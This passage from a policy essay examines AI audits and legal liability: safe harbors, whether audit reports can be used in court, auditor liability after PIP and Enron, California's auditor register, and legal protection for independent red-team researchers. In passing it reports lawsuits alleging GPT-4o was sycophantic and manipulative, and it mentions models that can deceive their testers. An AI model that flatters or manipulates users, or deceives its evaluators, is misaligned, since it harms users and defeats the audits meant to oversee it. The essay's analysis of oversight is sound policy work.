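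|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Take the precaution | $7m | $5m | $0 |
| Protection, but the audit ignores the precaution | Skip the precaution | $2m | $10m | $8m |
| Protection, and the certificate requires the precaution | Take the precaution | $3m | $5m | $4m |

If the audit doesn't check for the precaution, taking it reduces the certified company's expected payments from $2 million to $1 million. The precaution costs $2 million, so the company skips it and the expected harm doubles.

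A certificate that requires the precaution makes no one safer, because the company would have taken the precaution without any protection from lawsuits. Without that protection, its total cost would have been $7 million with the precaution and $10 million without it. The certificate lowers the company's cost from $7 million to $3 million and leaves the victims $4 million worse off.

Protection is more useful where lawsuits alone don't work well. In the earlier example, a company that loses in court only 30% of the time skipped the precaution and expected to pay $3 million. With a certificate that requires the precaution, it would spend $2 million and expect to pay $0.3 million in damages. The total of $2.3 million is less than $3 million, so the company would take the precaution and the expected harm would halve.

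This is the best argument for a safe harbor, and it's a serious one for AI because causation is so hard to prove. But it holds only if the certificate requires the right precaution and the audit costs less than $700,000 a year. Above that, the company would do better without the audit. The US Chamber of Commerce estimates that an audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is close to the limit. Even if both conditions were met, victims would collect less than they do now when they win.

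Protection from lawsuits wouldn't persuade the company that has only $100 million to take the precaution. It expects to pay at most $1 million a year in damages, so it wouldn't spend $2 million on the precaution to earn a certificate.

The strength of the protection also matters. In the original example, the solvent company would keep taking a precaution that the audit ignored as long as the certificate removed less than 60% of its liability. A weak presumption might well remove less than that, but an affirmative defence like the one in SB 813's first version probably wouldn't. So if legislators doubt the quality of the audits, they should give a passed audit less legal weight.

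Audits check some precautions and miss others. If passing one strongly protects a company from lawsuits, the company has more reason to take the precautions the auditor checks and less reason to take the rest. This is tolerable for a product whose dangers engineers have understood for decades, but much riskier for AI, where a company may discover a new danger a month after the audit. The company should then investigate and act quickly, but it would have less financial reason to do so if its certificate still protected it.

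A certificate could also give developers a clearer idea of how much care a court will demand, reducing the uncertainty that Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson studied. But much of this benefit comes from publishing a good standard, and courts can consider the standard without having to follow it.

### What a narrower protection would look like

Legislators who still want to reward audits could limit the protection to the risk that the auditors examined, as Texas law does in product cases. If the auditors had tested a chatbot's answers to single medical questions, the company could rely on the result in a case about one bad answer, but not in a case like Winters's, where the alleged fault developed over months.

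A company should also lose the protection if it misled its auditors, or if it learned of a danger after the audit and did nothing. Substantial changes to the model should end the protection until someone has tested the new version. These conditions would give lawyers more to argue about, which would reduce the certainty that companies want, but without them the certificate could protect a product that the auditors never saw.

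Legislators could also follow Connecticut's data breach law and limit only punitive damages, so that injured people could still recover their losses. That would be a reasonable compromise for ordinary injuries but a bad one for catastrophic risks, because it would rule out the punitive awards that Gabriel Weil proposes.

For now, California's final rule seems about right. Auditors of AI systems don't yet have settled standards, and no state has shown that its auditors can reliably find the faults that injure people. Letting juries hear about an audit rewards companies whose auditors examined the right risks, and a jury can give a superficial audit very little weight. The obvious risk is that too few companies will volunteer for audits. If that happens after California designates its first IVOs, legislators could require audits, as Illinois has done, before offering to limit what injured people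 can recover.

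## Can an audit report be used against the company that commissioned it?

A company considering an audit also has to think about what happens if the audit finds problems. Suppose an auditor warns a company that its chatbot suggests seeing a doctor less often the longer users discuss their symptoms. The company launches the chatbot anyway, and six months later a patient ends up in hospital after weeks of such conversations. In the United States, the patient's lawyers can usually get the report and may well show it to a jury.

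### From the auditor's report to the jury

The plaintiff's lawyers would start by demanding the company's records of safety testing. In discovery, each side must normally hand over relevant documents unless a privilege protects them or producing them would be a burden out of proportion to the case. A confidentiality clause in the audit contract doesn't change this, though a judge can forbid the lawyers from sharing trade secrets. The lawyers can also subpoena the auditor. If the company destroys its own copy of the report when it expects a lawsuit, a judge may penalise it.

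The company might then claim that the report is privileged. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains the two main protections. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to seek or give legal advice, including those with consultants whose expertise the lawyer needs. Work-product immunity covers material that a company or its lawyers prepared because they reasonably expected a lawsuit, although the other side can sometimes overcome it by showing substantial need. Neither protection covers an annual audit meant to reassure customers. Even when a report is privileged, the facts in it are not, so the company couldn't hide its chatbot's answers by sending them to a lawyer.

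Some companies have asked for a separate privilege for honest self-criticism, but courts have mostly been reluctant to recognize one. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to let a cruise line withhold its routine safety reviews from an injured seaman. The court reasoned that companies already have many incentives to carry out such reviews, including avoiding lawsuits.

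The judge must also decide what the jury may use the report for. The hearsay rule limits the use of out-of-court statements as proof that they are true, so the auditor might have to testify that the chatbot was dangerous. But the patient can generally use the report to show that the company received a warning, which matters whether or not the auditor was right.

In a negligence case, an audit report that warned of the harm helps to prove that the company could have foreseen it. If the auditor recommended a cheap safeguard, the report can also be evidence of what a careful company would have done. The report could hurt the company even more if the plaintiff seeks punitive damages. In California, a plaintiff can win these by proving that the company consciously disregarded people's safety and that an officer, director or managing agent was responsible. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), Ford's own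 crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear collisions. A jury awarded a badly burned teenager $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million.

Delaware's oversight cases encourage directors to ask for safety findings, but a finding that the board receives and does not act on is much stronger evidence for punitive damages than one that reaches only an engineer. The best response is to repair the fault, which also makes the report evidence of care. Avoiding audits makes conscious disregard harder to prove, but it is less reliable protection because a jury can decide that a careful company would have looked for the problem.

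An unfavourable audit report is probably less dangerous to a company in the European Union than in the United States. Courts can order disclosure under the new Product Liability Directive, but more narrowly than in American discovery. Liability under the directive doesn't depend on what the company knew, and most EU countries don't award punitive damages. But if the company defies an order to disclose the report, the court will presume that the product was defective, which could lose the company the case. The report could also defeat a defence that nobody could have discovered the defect when the company sold the product.

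### Company warnings as evidence

Lawyers are already using AI companies' own warnings against them. Plaintiffs in seven lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative, according to Fortune (2025). If the plaintiffs obtain those warnings in discovery, they will have the kind of evidence that Grimshaw had against Ford.

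A lawsuit from November 2026 relies partly on the defendants' own public statements. Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' acknowledgements that their technology could someday destroy humanity. As examples of such statements, Swenson cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and Elon Musk of SpaceX, who warned of "civilization destruction".

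The non-profits allege violations of California's unfair competition law, and say they had to divert resources from other work to the threat. The court has not ruled on the claims, and an order to halt a whole industry's research would be extraordinary. But the suit shows that a company's candor can expose it to legal risk even without an audit. An audit finding could be more useful to an injured person than a chief executive's forecast, because it concerns a particular product and may identify the repair that the company failed to make.

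It would be bad if executives responded by keeping quiet. Their warnings help legislators and the public understand the risks, and a company that hides a known danger from its users may be liable for failing to warn them.

### What lawyers did to cybersecurity reports

No court appears to have decided whether an AI company's safety audit is privileged. The closest ruling may be *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), where a federal judge protected the prompts that lawyers for a group of authors had written to test ChatGPT before suing. An AI company's lawyers could make a similar argument about tests they designed for a lawsuit, but the argument would be much weaker for an ordinary audit. New York employers who paid for bias audits but didn't publish them may have feared lawsuits, though they could have had other reasons.

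The evidence from cybersecurity is better, because courts have ruled repeatedly on reports that companies commission after a data breach. The best-known case concerns a 2019 breach in which a hacker stole the personal data of 100 million Capital One customers. The bank hired a law firm the day after it discovered the breach, and together they hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant sent its report first to the lawyers, who shared it with the bank's legal department, its board and some technical staff.

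In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers suing it. Schwarcz and colleagues explain that the bank had not shown that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report if no lawsuit had been likely. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach, and its managers had used the report for business purposes. In a similar case, the law firm Clark Hill had to hand over a report even though its outside lawyers had directed the consultant under an agreement made after the breach. According to Alston & Bird (2021), the court found that Clark Hill had wanted security expertise rather than legal advice.

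Companies sometimes win these disputes. In 2015 a judge largely protected from disclosure the work of a team that Target had set up to help its lawyers, separately from its ordinary investigation of a breach. Privacy World (2021) argued that companies could still protect a report prepared for litigation, though Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* reports that some courts remain sceptical.

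Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, about how companies responded to this uncertainty. Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited which employees could see the findings, and preferred security firms that didn't know the client's systems. They increasingly told investigators not to write a final report, especially when the client's security had been poor. They also commonly refused to share written findings with insurers and regulators.

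An AI company's lawyers could likewise respond to a serious incident by hiring an evaluator, asking for a phone call instead of a written report, and keeping the conclusions from the engineers who need them. Another incident would then be more likely, and an auditor who arrived a year later would find little written record of the first.

The interviews give less reason to worry about routine audits. American courts rarely protect cybersecurity work done before a breach from disclosure, yet the researchers found only limited evidence that fear of disclosure affected that work. An annual AI audit is more like a routine security assessment than a breach investigation. The comparison is imperfect, since many companies need security assessments to satisfy customers, insurers or regulators, while an AI company can more easily cancel a voluntary audit. The interviews also can't show how many extra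 breaches the lawyers' precautions caused.

### How environmental law dealt with the problem

American environmental regulators faced the same difficulty in the 1990s. A large plant can't find all its violations without looking systematically. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) gives the example of Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points in Texas for leaks. But a company that looks may create a record that a regulator or a neighbour can use against it.

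At least 24 states responded with laws that made environmental audits privileged, reduced or removed penalties for violations that companies reported voluntarily, or did both. Texas's audit privilege act, for example, generally protects a qualifying report from use in civil lawsuits and administrative proceedings, according to a guide from TCEQ, the state's environmental agency. But a company can lose that protection if it doesn't promptly start to correct a violation.

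The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Justice Department encouraged audits but opposed privilege and immunity, according to FindLaw. In 1995 the EPA introduced its Audit Policy, which offers lower penalties to companies that find, report and correct their own violations. The agency can waive the part of a fine based on the violation's seriousness, while still collecting what the company saved by breaking the rules. It also agrees not to recommend criminal prosecution if the company meets the conditions. EPA guidance gives companies 21 days from discovery to report a violation and excludes violations that caused serious actual harm.

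Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Many of these were paperwork failures, such as not reporting chemical emissions, and companies were less likely to use the policy for serious pollution. The policy therefore seems to have worked best for problems that companies could admit with little consequence.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) examined the role of regulatory enforcement in facilities' decisions to report themselves. An earlier version, *Turning Themselves In*, found that facilities were more likely to report if they had recently faced an inspection or enforcement action, or if the EPA had singled them out for scrutiny. It found some evidence that state immunity laws encouraged reporting, but none that audit privilege did.

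The study measured reports to the EPA, so it doesn't prove that privilege failed. A privilege might encourage companies to carry out more audits without telling anyone, and those audits could still reduce pollution if managers fixed what they found.

In a second study, Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, asked whether facilities that reported themselves became safer. They matched 688 of these facilities with others in the same industry that had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The whole sample contained 19,986 facilities. For those that had to publish data on toxic chemicals, they also compared accidental and other one-time releases, such as those from ruptured tanks:

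| Change after self-reporting, compared with matched facilities | All facilities | Clean recent record | Recent violations or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time toxic releases | 20% fewer | 23% fewer | No clear change |
| Clean air inspections | 17% fewer | 23% fewer | No clear change |

Self-reporting seems to have been a good sign of improvement at facilities that already followed the rules, and inspectors treated it as one. It was not a reliable sign at other facilities. Even where facilities improved, the results don't prove that self-reporting was the cause, because a facility might report violations just when a new manager replaces old equipment, and matching facilities on their past records can't rule that out.

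Lower penalties can supplement inspections of AI companies but can't replace them, because a developer has little reason to confess to a regulator that would never have found the problem. Lower fines also don't stop injured people from suing, and someone like Scott Winters could still demand the audit report.

### Who can read an Illinois audit report?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will make it harder for the largest AI developers to keep audit findings vague or unwritten. The auditor's annual report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements, the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed.

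The developer has 30 days from receiving the report to publish the summary and redacted copy. It may remove only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It may not remove material just because it is embarrassing or could lead to a lawsuit. The developer must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

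The auditor is entitled to the unredacted material it reasonably needs, but the developer can make the auditor read it on the premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. State officials can ask only for a copy with the permitted redactions, and DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full text. If officials obtain an unredacted copy, the public can't get it through a freedom of information request.

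The Act's rules on frameworks, audits and remedies don't make the report privileged or limit its use in court. They create no new right to sue but preserve existing ones. Someone with an ordinary negligence claim could therefore ask a court for the full report, and the company would struggle to argue that it commissioned a compulsory annual audit to get legal advice. The claimant might then see passages that the state's emergency management agency has never read. This will matter mainly for catastrophic risks, since the audit doesn't have to cover everyday medical advice.

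### Privilege, confidential reporting, lower penalties or compulsory audits?

An example shows both a benefit and a drawback of privilege. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a chatbot has a fault costing $4 million to repair, and a 20% chance that it has a different fault costing $15 million. Either fault would cause $20 million of expected harm if left unrepaired. Victims would recover half of that, so the company would expect to pay $10 million. If victims could use an audit report that had identified the fault, easier proof and punitive damages would raise the expected payment to $30 million. The audit costs $300,000 and always finds the fault.

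| Rule | What the company does | Its expected cost | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary audit, usable in court | Skips the audit | $4.0m | $8m |
| Voluntary audit, privileged | Commissions it and repairs only the cheaper fault | $3.1m | $4m |
| Compulsory audit, usable in court | Repairs either fault | $4.1m | $0 |

With a voluntary audit that victims could use, the company would spend $4.1 million, slightly more than it expects to pay without an audit, so it would not commission one. With privilege, it would commission the audit but still not make the expensive repair. If that repair cost $14 million instead, the company would commission an audit even if victims could use it, and would repair whatever it found. Privilege would then increase the expected harm from zero to $4 million. Privilege is therefore worth having only if fear of lawsuits prevents audits, and the cybersecurity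 interviews suggest that this fear has a limited effect on routine ones.

Confidential filing with a regulator is a better choice when officials need to know about a danger before the public can safely read about it. But under the usual American rule, a company that shows a privileged document to a regulator can no longer withhold it from people who sue. Congress made an exception for banks, and legislators could do the same for AI companies' privileged incident reports. Someone also has to read the filings. According to the National Law Review, the EPA's inspector general recommended better screening of self-reported violations so that possible crimes and imminent hazards got attention.

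Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping investigators' work after an incident confidential, whether or not a lawyer is involved, while requiring companies to disclose specific evidence and analysis about what happened. American law already takes a similar approach to transport accidents, letting lawyers in a damages suit use the factual reports of National Transportation Safety Board investigators but not the Board's conclusions about the cause. The law could likewise require an AI company to hand over conversation logs and test results while letting it keep its evaluator's recommendations confidential. The evaluator could then speak frankly to the engineers, and injured people would still get the facts.

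Routine audits of the largest developers should be compulsory, and the reports should not be legally privileged. If audits are compulsory, a company can't avoid them for fear that the findings will be used in a lawsuit, though it may still press the auditor to soften the wording. Legislators could also reduce fines, and perhaps punitive damages, but only for companies that promptly report and fix the problems an auditor finds.

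## Who answers when an auditor gets it wrong?

Even a compulsory audit can miss a fault, and an auditor that wants to keep a client may play down what it finds. An injured patient would normally sue the chatbot's maker, but the maker may be bankrupt, while the auditor may have money or insurance.

The company that hired the auditor can sue if the auditor did a bad job. The patient usually has no contract with the auditor, so they have to show that the auditor also owed them a duty of care, and courts have often refused to recognise one.

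### Duties to people who didn't hire the auditor

The best-known refusal is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). The accounting firm Touche, Niven certified that Fred Stern & Company, a rubber importer, was worth about $1 million. Stern was insolvent, and its books included about $700,000 that no customer owed. Touche supplied 32 signed copies of its certificate, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders but not knowing which ones. Ultramares, a lender, relied on the certificate and lost its money.

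A jury awarded Ultramares about $187,000 for negligence, but New York's highest court rejected the claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Ultramares could still try to prove fraud, which Cardozo thought could include certifying accounts without genuinely believing in them.

Later courts were less strict. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), Britain's House of Lords accepted that people who give careless information can be liable to someone who reasonably relies on it, although a disclaimer protected the bank in that case. Many American states now hold an auditor liable to a limited group of people it knew would use its report. California's Supreme Court declined to go much further in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). It reasoned that investors can protect themselves, and that wider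 liability might make audits scarcer without making them more accurate.

Under these rules, a hospital that received an audit report before buying a chatbot might have a claim against the auditor for its financial losses. A job applicant who lost an offer because of a badly audited hiring tool probably wouldn't, since they never saw the audit.

Liability works differently for physical injury. If someone carelessly carries out a safety check for a company, American courts can hold them liable to the people the check was meant to protect, provided the carelessness increased the danger or people relied on the check. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped on her kitchen floor in new shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine. She alleged that Hearst, the publisher, had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. A California appeal court let her sue for negligent misrepresentation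 because Hearst had presented itself as an independent examiner and profited from shoppers' trust in the seal. But the court refused to hold Hearst strictly liable, as a manufacturer would be.

By this reasoning, a certifier that uses a seal to tell users a chatbot is safe for medical questions could be liable if it never tested the chatbot on such questions. A certifier that checks a company's management procedures under ISO/IEC 42001 is much safer from such a claim, because its certificate doesn't cover the chatbot's answers and most patients have never heard of the certificate.

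### The PIP breast implants

The most important European litigation over a certifier concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold breast implants. From about 2001, PIP filled many of them with a cheap industrial silicone that no authority had approved for medical use. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went out of business. About 300,000 women in 65 countries had received its implants, which ruptured more often than other brands' implants. In 2013 a French court sentenced the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

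European law required PIP to use a notified body, and in 1997 PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. TÜV had to assess PIP's quality system, examine the design file for the implants, and make periodic visits to check that PIP was following the approved system. It made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced. It never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant examined. Mas later admitted that he had ordered his employees to hide the truth from TÜV.

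PIP's business records could have exposed the fraud, because the company was buying far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. The dispute in court was largely about whether TÜV should have examined those records.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. A German court referred questions in the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply with the law, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The Court of Justice also held that notified bodies were there to protect patients, but left national law to decide when a careless one must compensate patients.

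Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim a few months later, because nothing showed that TÜV had breached its duties. In 2020, however, it revived a health insurer's claim and accepted that German law could make a notified body liable for failing to protect patients. The French courts changed direction more than once:

| Year | French court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon Commercial Court | TÜV liable to more than 1,600 women |
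| 2015 | Aix-en-Provence Court of Appeal | Overturned the 2013 judgment |
| 2017 | Toulon Commercial Court | In another case, ordered TÜV to pay €60 million in provisional damages to about 20,000 women |
| 2018 | Court of Cassation | Quashed the 2015 decision and ordered a new hearing |
| 2021 | Paris Court of Appeal | TÜV negligent, in a case involving about 2,700 women |

TÜV maintained that it had done its job and that PIP had deceived it too. This defence is reasonable for an auditor that followed the rules and had no warning, but weaker if the job included checking purchases of raw materials, as the claimants argued. The women who won in Paris had waited eleven years after the fraud was discovered, and experts still had to assess many individual losses.

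### What PIP means for AI certifiers in Europe

The EU tightened its rules on medical devices after the scandal. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products. These rules also cover AI systems that count as medical devices and need a notified body.

The AI Act's own procedure, which will apply mainly to some biometric systems, doesn't require unannounced visits, but it gives notified bodies considerable access to training and test data. They must also run their own tests if they aren't satisfied with the company's. A certifier of facial recognition software could therefore do much more than TÜV did at PIP. If it ignored reports that the software often misidentified black women, it would also struggle to argue that it had no warning.

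No court has yet ruled on whether the reasoning in *Schmitt* applies to the AI Act. It probably does, because the Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and notified bodies help to enforce it. But the Act has no rule on compensation, and the new Product Liability Directive doesn't list certifiers among the businesses it makes liable. Someone harmed by a badly certified system would have to prove fault under national law, and the outcome could differ from country to country, as it did for the women with PIP implants. The Act requires notified bodies to carry appropriate liability insurance (unless their government takes on the liability) but sets no minimum amount.

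Where companies assess their own high-risk systems, as most will, there is no certifier to sue.

### Financial auditing after Enron

Lawsuits are only one way to discipline auditors. The United States began to supervise them directly after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001.

Enron hid debts and inflated its profits for years while its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so a strict audit could have put about $52 million a year at risk. Andersen's staff also destroyed Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

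Enron's investors recovered more than $7 billion through lawsuits, mostly from banks that had done business with the company. Andersen, Enron's auditor, paid only a small part, because an auditor that has lost its clients can't pay much.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It prohibited auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit, and required audit firms to replace the partner in charge of an audit every five years. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, rather than the company's managers. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors read the working papers of selected audits and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB can fine auditors or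 ban them from the work. Public companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees.

The evidence suggests that inspection helped. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in foreign countries that let the PCAOB inspect them with auditors in countries that refused. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

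These are indirect measures, and PCAOB inspectors still find many bad audits. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB picks many of the audits it reviews because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

Audit firms can also cheat on inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and reworked some of the files in advance. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The re-checks in Gujarat avoided this problem because they were random and unannounced, and an inspectorate for AI audits should do the same.

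### California's register of AI auditors

California is the first state to set up a system for supervising AI auditors in general. Governor Newsom signed the law, AB 1405, alongside SB 813 in September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the text. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. As in SB 813, these audits examine a company's controls for complying with state law.

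Auditors must disclose their qualifications, the standards they use and the basis for any claims about how accurate their methods are, but they can register without passing an exam or having a minimum amount of experience. The state's website must make clear that registration is not an endorsement. However, auditors must also put their registration number on their advertisements, and some customers may mistake the number for a sign of approval.

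The rules on conflicts of interest are more demanding. An auditor can't have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though its fee for the audit doesn't count. It also can't audit a system or process that it materially helped to design or run. That rule would have been useful at Jensen Farms, where a private auditor's advice influenced the purchase of a machine. Individuals can't audit work they were materially responsible for as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.

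The rule on auditors going to work for a client is weaker. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterward still has a reason to be lenient. By contrast, under Sarbanes-Oxley, an accounting firm generally can't audit a public company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit for the firm within the past year.

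Every report must describe the audit's limitations, including important gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years, so a court could later compare them with the report. The auditor can't punish its employees for reporting its violations to the authorities.

An auditor can be removed from the register and referred to the attorney general for any violation of the law. The agency must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. If the auditor is a licensed accountant in good standing, the state's accountancy board investigates instead. The 2025 version, described in the California Legislature's *AB 1405*, prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report. The final law has no such clause, although a dishonest auditor would presumably break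 the duty to use objective and impartial judgment.

The agency can investigate after it receives a complaint, but it has no duty to routinely inspect auditors' work. New York's hiring law shows how little a regulator may find by waiting for complaints. A company that bought a lenient audit won't complain about it, and the people the company harms may never see the report.

It may also be hard to prove that an audit was bad. The law requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist, but often they don't. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, described California's laws as a first step and told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when expectations are defined. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the state had not yet required any independent AI audits, so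 there may be little to supervise under the register at first.

AB 1405 has no provisions on compensation. It neither creates nor removes a right to sue a careless auditor, so a patient would still depend on cases like *Hanberry*. An auditor's violation of the conflict-of-interest rules might help prove negligence.

### A federal bill that would shield verifiers

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would prohibit a licensed verifier (an IVO) from knowingly misstating or omitting material facts in its reports. The lead assessor would have to certify that each report was accurate, and the government could revoke the verifier's licence for breaking the rules. The section on verifiers sets daily fines for developers but none for verifiers, though lying to a federal agency is already a crime.

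The same section would make verifiers almost impossible to sue over a catastrophe. If a model that a licensed verifier had assessed caused catastrophic harm, the verifier would be immune from all claims except those for death or serious physical injury caused by its "willful misconduct". That would rule out claims for carelessness, and possibly even for recklessness. Claimants would need clear and convincing evidence, and couldn't demand any documents until the verifier had had a chance to get the case dismissed.

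The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the federal law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and treatments. That law also provides a compensation fund, which the verifiers' immunity clause lacks. Andrew Freedman of Fathom hopes verifiers will answer for real-world outcomes, but under this clause they would answer to the regulator that licenses them and hardly at all to the people harmed by their mistakes.

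The clause may be dropped from the updated bill. Representative Trahan released a summary of that bill on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

There is a serious argument for giving auditors some protection from liability. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the private assessment industry would have to be built from scratch, and no new firm could pay for a catastrophe. Credit rating agencies show how assessors can react to liability. In July 2010 Congress removed a rule that had shielded them from certain claims when companies included their ratings in official documents for selling securities. The largest agencies then refused to let companies include their ratings. Sellers of bonds backed by car loans and similar debts had to disclose the bonds' ratings in these documents, so the refusal threatened to halt public sales. Within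 days the Securities and Exchange Commission suspended the requirement.

### How much liability would be enough?

An auditor doesn't need to face the full cost of an accident to have a reason to be thorough. Suppose a thorough audit costs the auditor $150,000 more than a superficial one. There is a 5% chance that the chatbot has a fault that only the thorough audit would find, and the fault would cause $40 million of harm. Victims who sue after a superficial audit win 30% of the time, and an auditor that was thorough owes nothing.

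| Auditor's position | Most it would pay | Expected payment after a superficial audit | Is the thorough audit cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune | $0 | $0 | No |
| Fully liable and able to pay | $40m | $600,000 | Yes |
| Liability capped at $15m and able to pay | $15m | $225,000 | Yes |
| Fully liable but has only $1m | $1m | $15,000 | No |

In this example, any cap above $10 million gives a solvent auditor enough reason to be thorough. Victims might recover less from the auditor, but they could still sue the company that made the chatbot. Germany already caps liability in financial auditing, where an auditor owes a listed client at most €16 million for ordinary negligence.

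A cap on liability doesn't help when an auditor has only $1 million and can't pay even the capped amount. Legislators could require auditors to carry insurance up to the cap. Victims would then get paid, but auditors would have little reason to be careful unless their premiums depended on the quality of their work.

The example also leaves out the risk that a court will blame a thorough auditor. Even good auditors miss things, and a missed fault can look obvious after someone has died. An unfair verdict is a much bigger threat to a small non-profit than to a large accounting firm with thousands of other clients.

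Audits can improve when small auditors leave the market. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing American public companies after Sarbanes-Oxley. On average, these firms had done worse work than those that stayed. The auditors who replaced them were more willing to warn that a client might fail.

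Liability could make AI audits less useful if it drove out specialist evaluators. Some of the most capable, such as METR, are small non-profits that might not survive a lawsuit. A large accounting firm could survive one, but it may know much less about how a model can deceive its testers. Auditors are also hard to discipline when there are very few of them. After Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms, prosecutors had good reason to hesitate before charging another, and in 2005 they agreed to defer prosecution of KPMG over illegal tax shelters.

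Capped liability with compulsory insurance therefore seems better than the immunity in the July bill. Auditors paid to carry out compulsory audits or issue public certificates should be liable for physical injuries their carelessness helps cause, and the cap shouldn't protect auditors who lied or were reckless. A public inspectorate should also re-check a sample of their work, because many bad audits never lead to an accident, so nobody sues.

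### Protecting researchers who test in good faith

Many researchers test AI systems without being hired by anyone. They don't issue certificates or promise the public that a product is safe, so they face little legal risk from injured users. They face more risk from the companies they criticise, which can close their accounts or threaten to sue them for breaking the terms of use.

Social media companies have shut out some researchers who studied them and sued others. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements on the platform. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, after it reported on hate speech on X. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism, but defending even a weak lawsuit is expensive.

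American law only partly protects AI researchers. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. But the policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover a researcher who tests a chatbot for bias or bad medical advice rather than for security flaws. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting this kind of research from the rules against bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought those rules were not the main obstacle.

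*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who follow established rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts for good-faith testing. Independent reviewers could help decide who qualifies, so that a company couldn't choose only friendly researchers.

Companies legitimately worry that when someone tries to extract instructions for a weapon, it is hard to tell a researcher from a criminal. Researchers could register in advance, avoid other people's private data, and give the company time to fix a dangerous flaw before publishing it. Legislators could require companies to honor the protection while leaving researchers liable for harm they cause deliberately or recklessly. Unlike a legal shield for certified companies, this would take nothing away from injured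 people, and it could give them evidence that a paid auditor missed.

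## Can insurance connect audits to liability?

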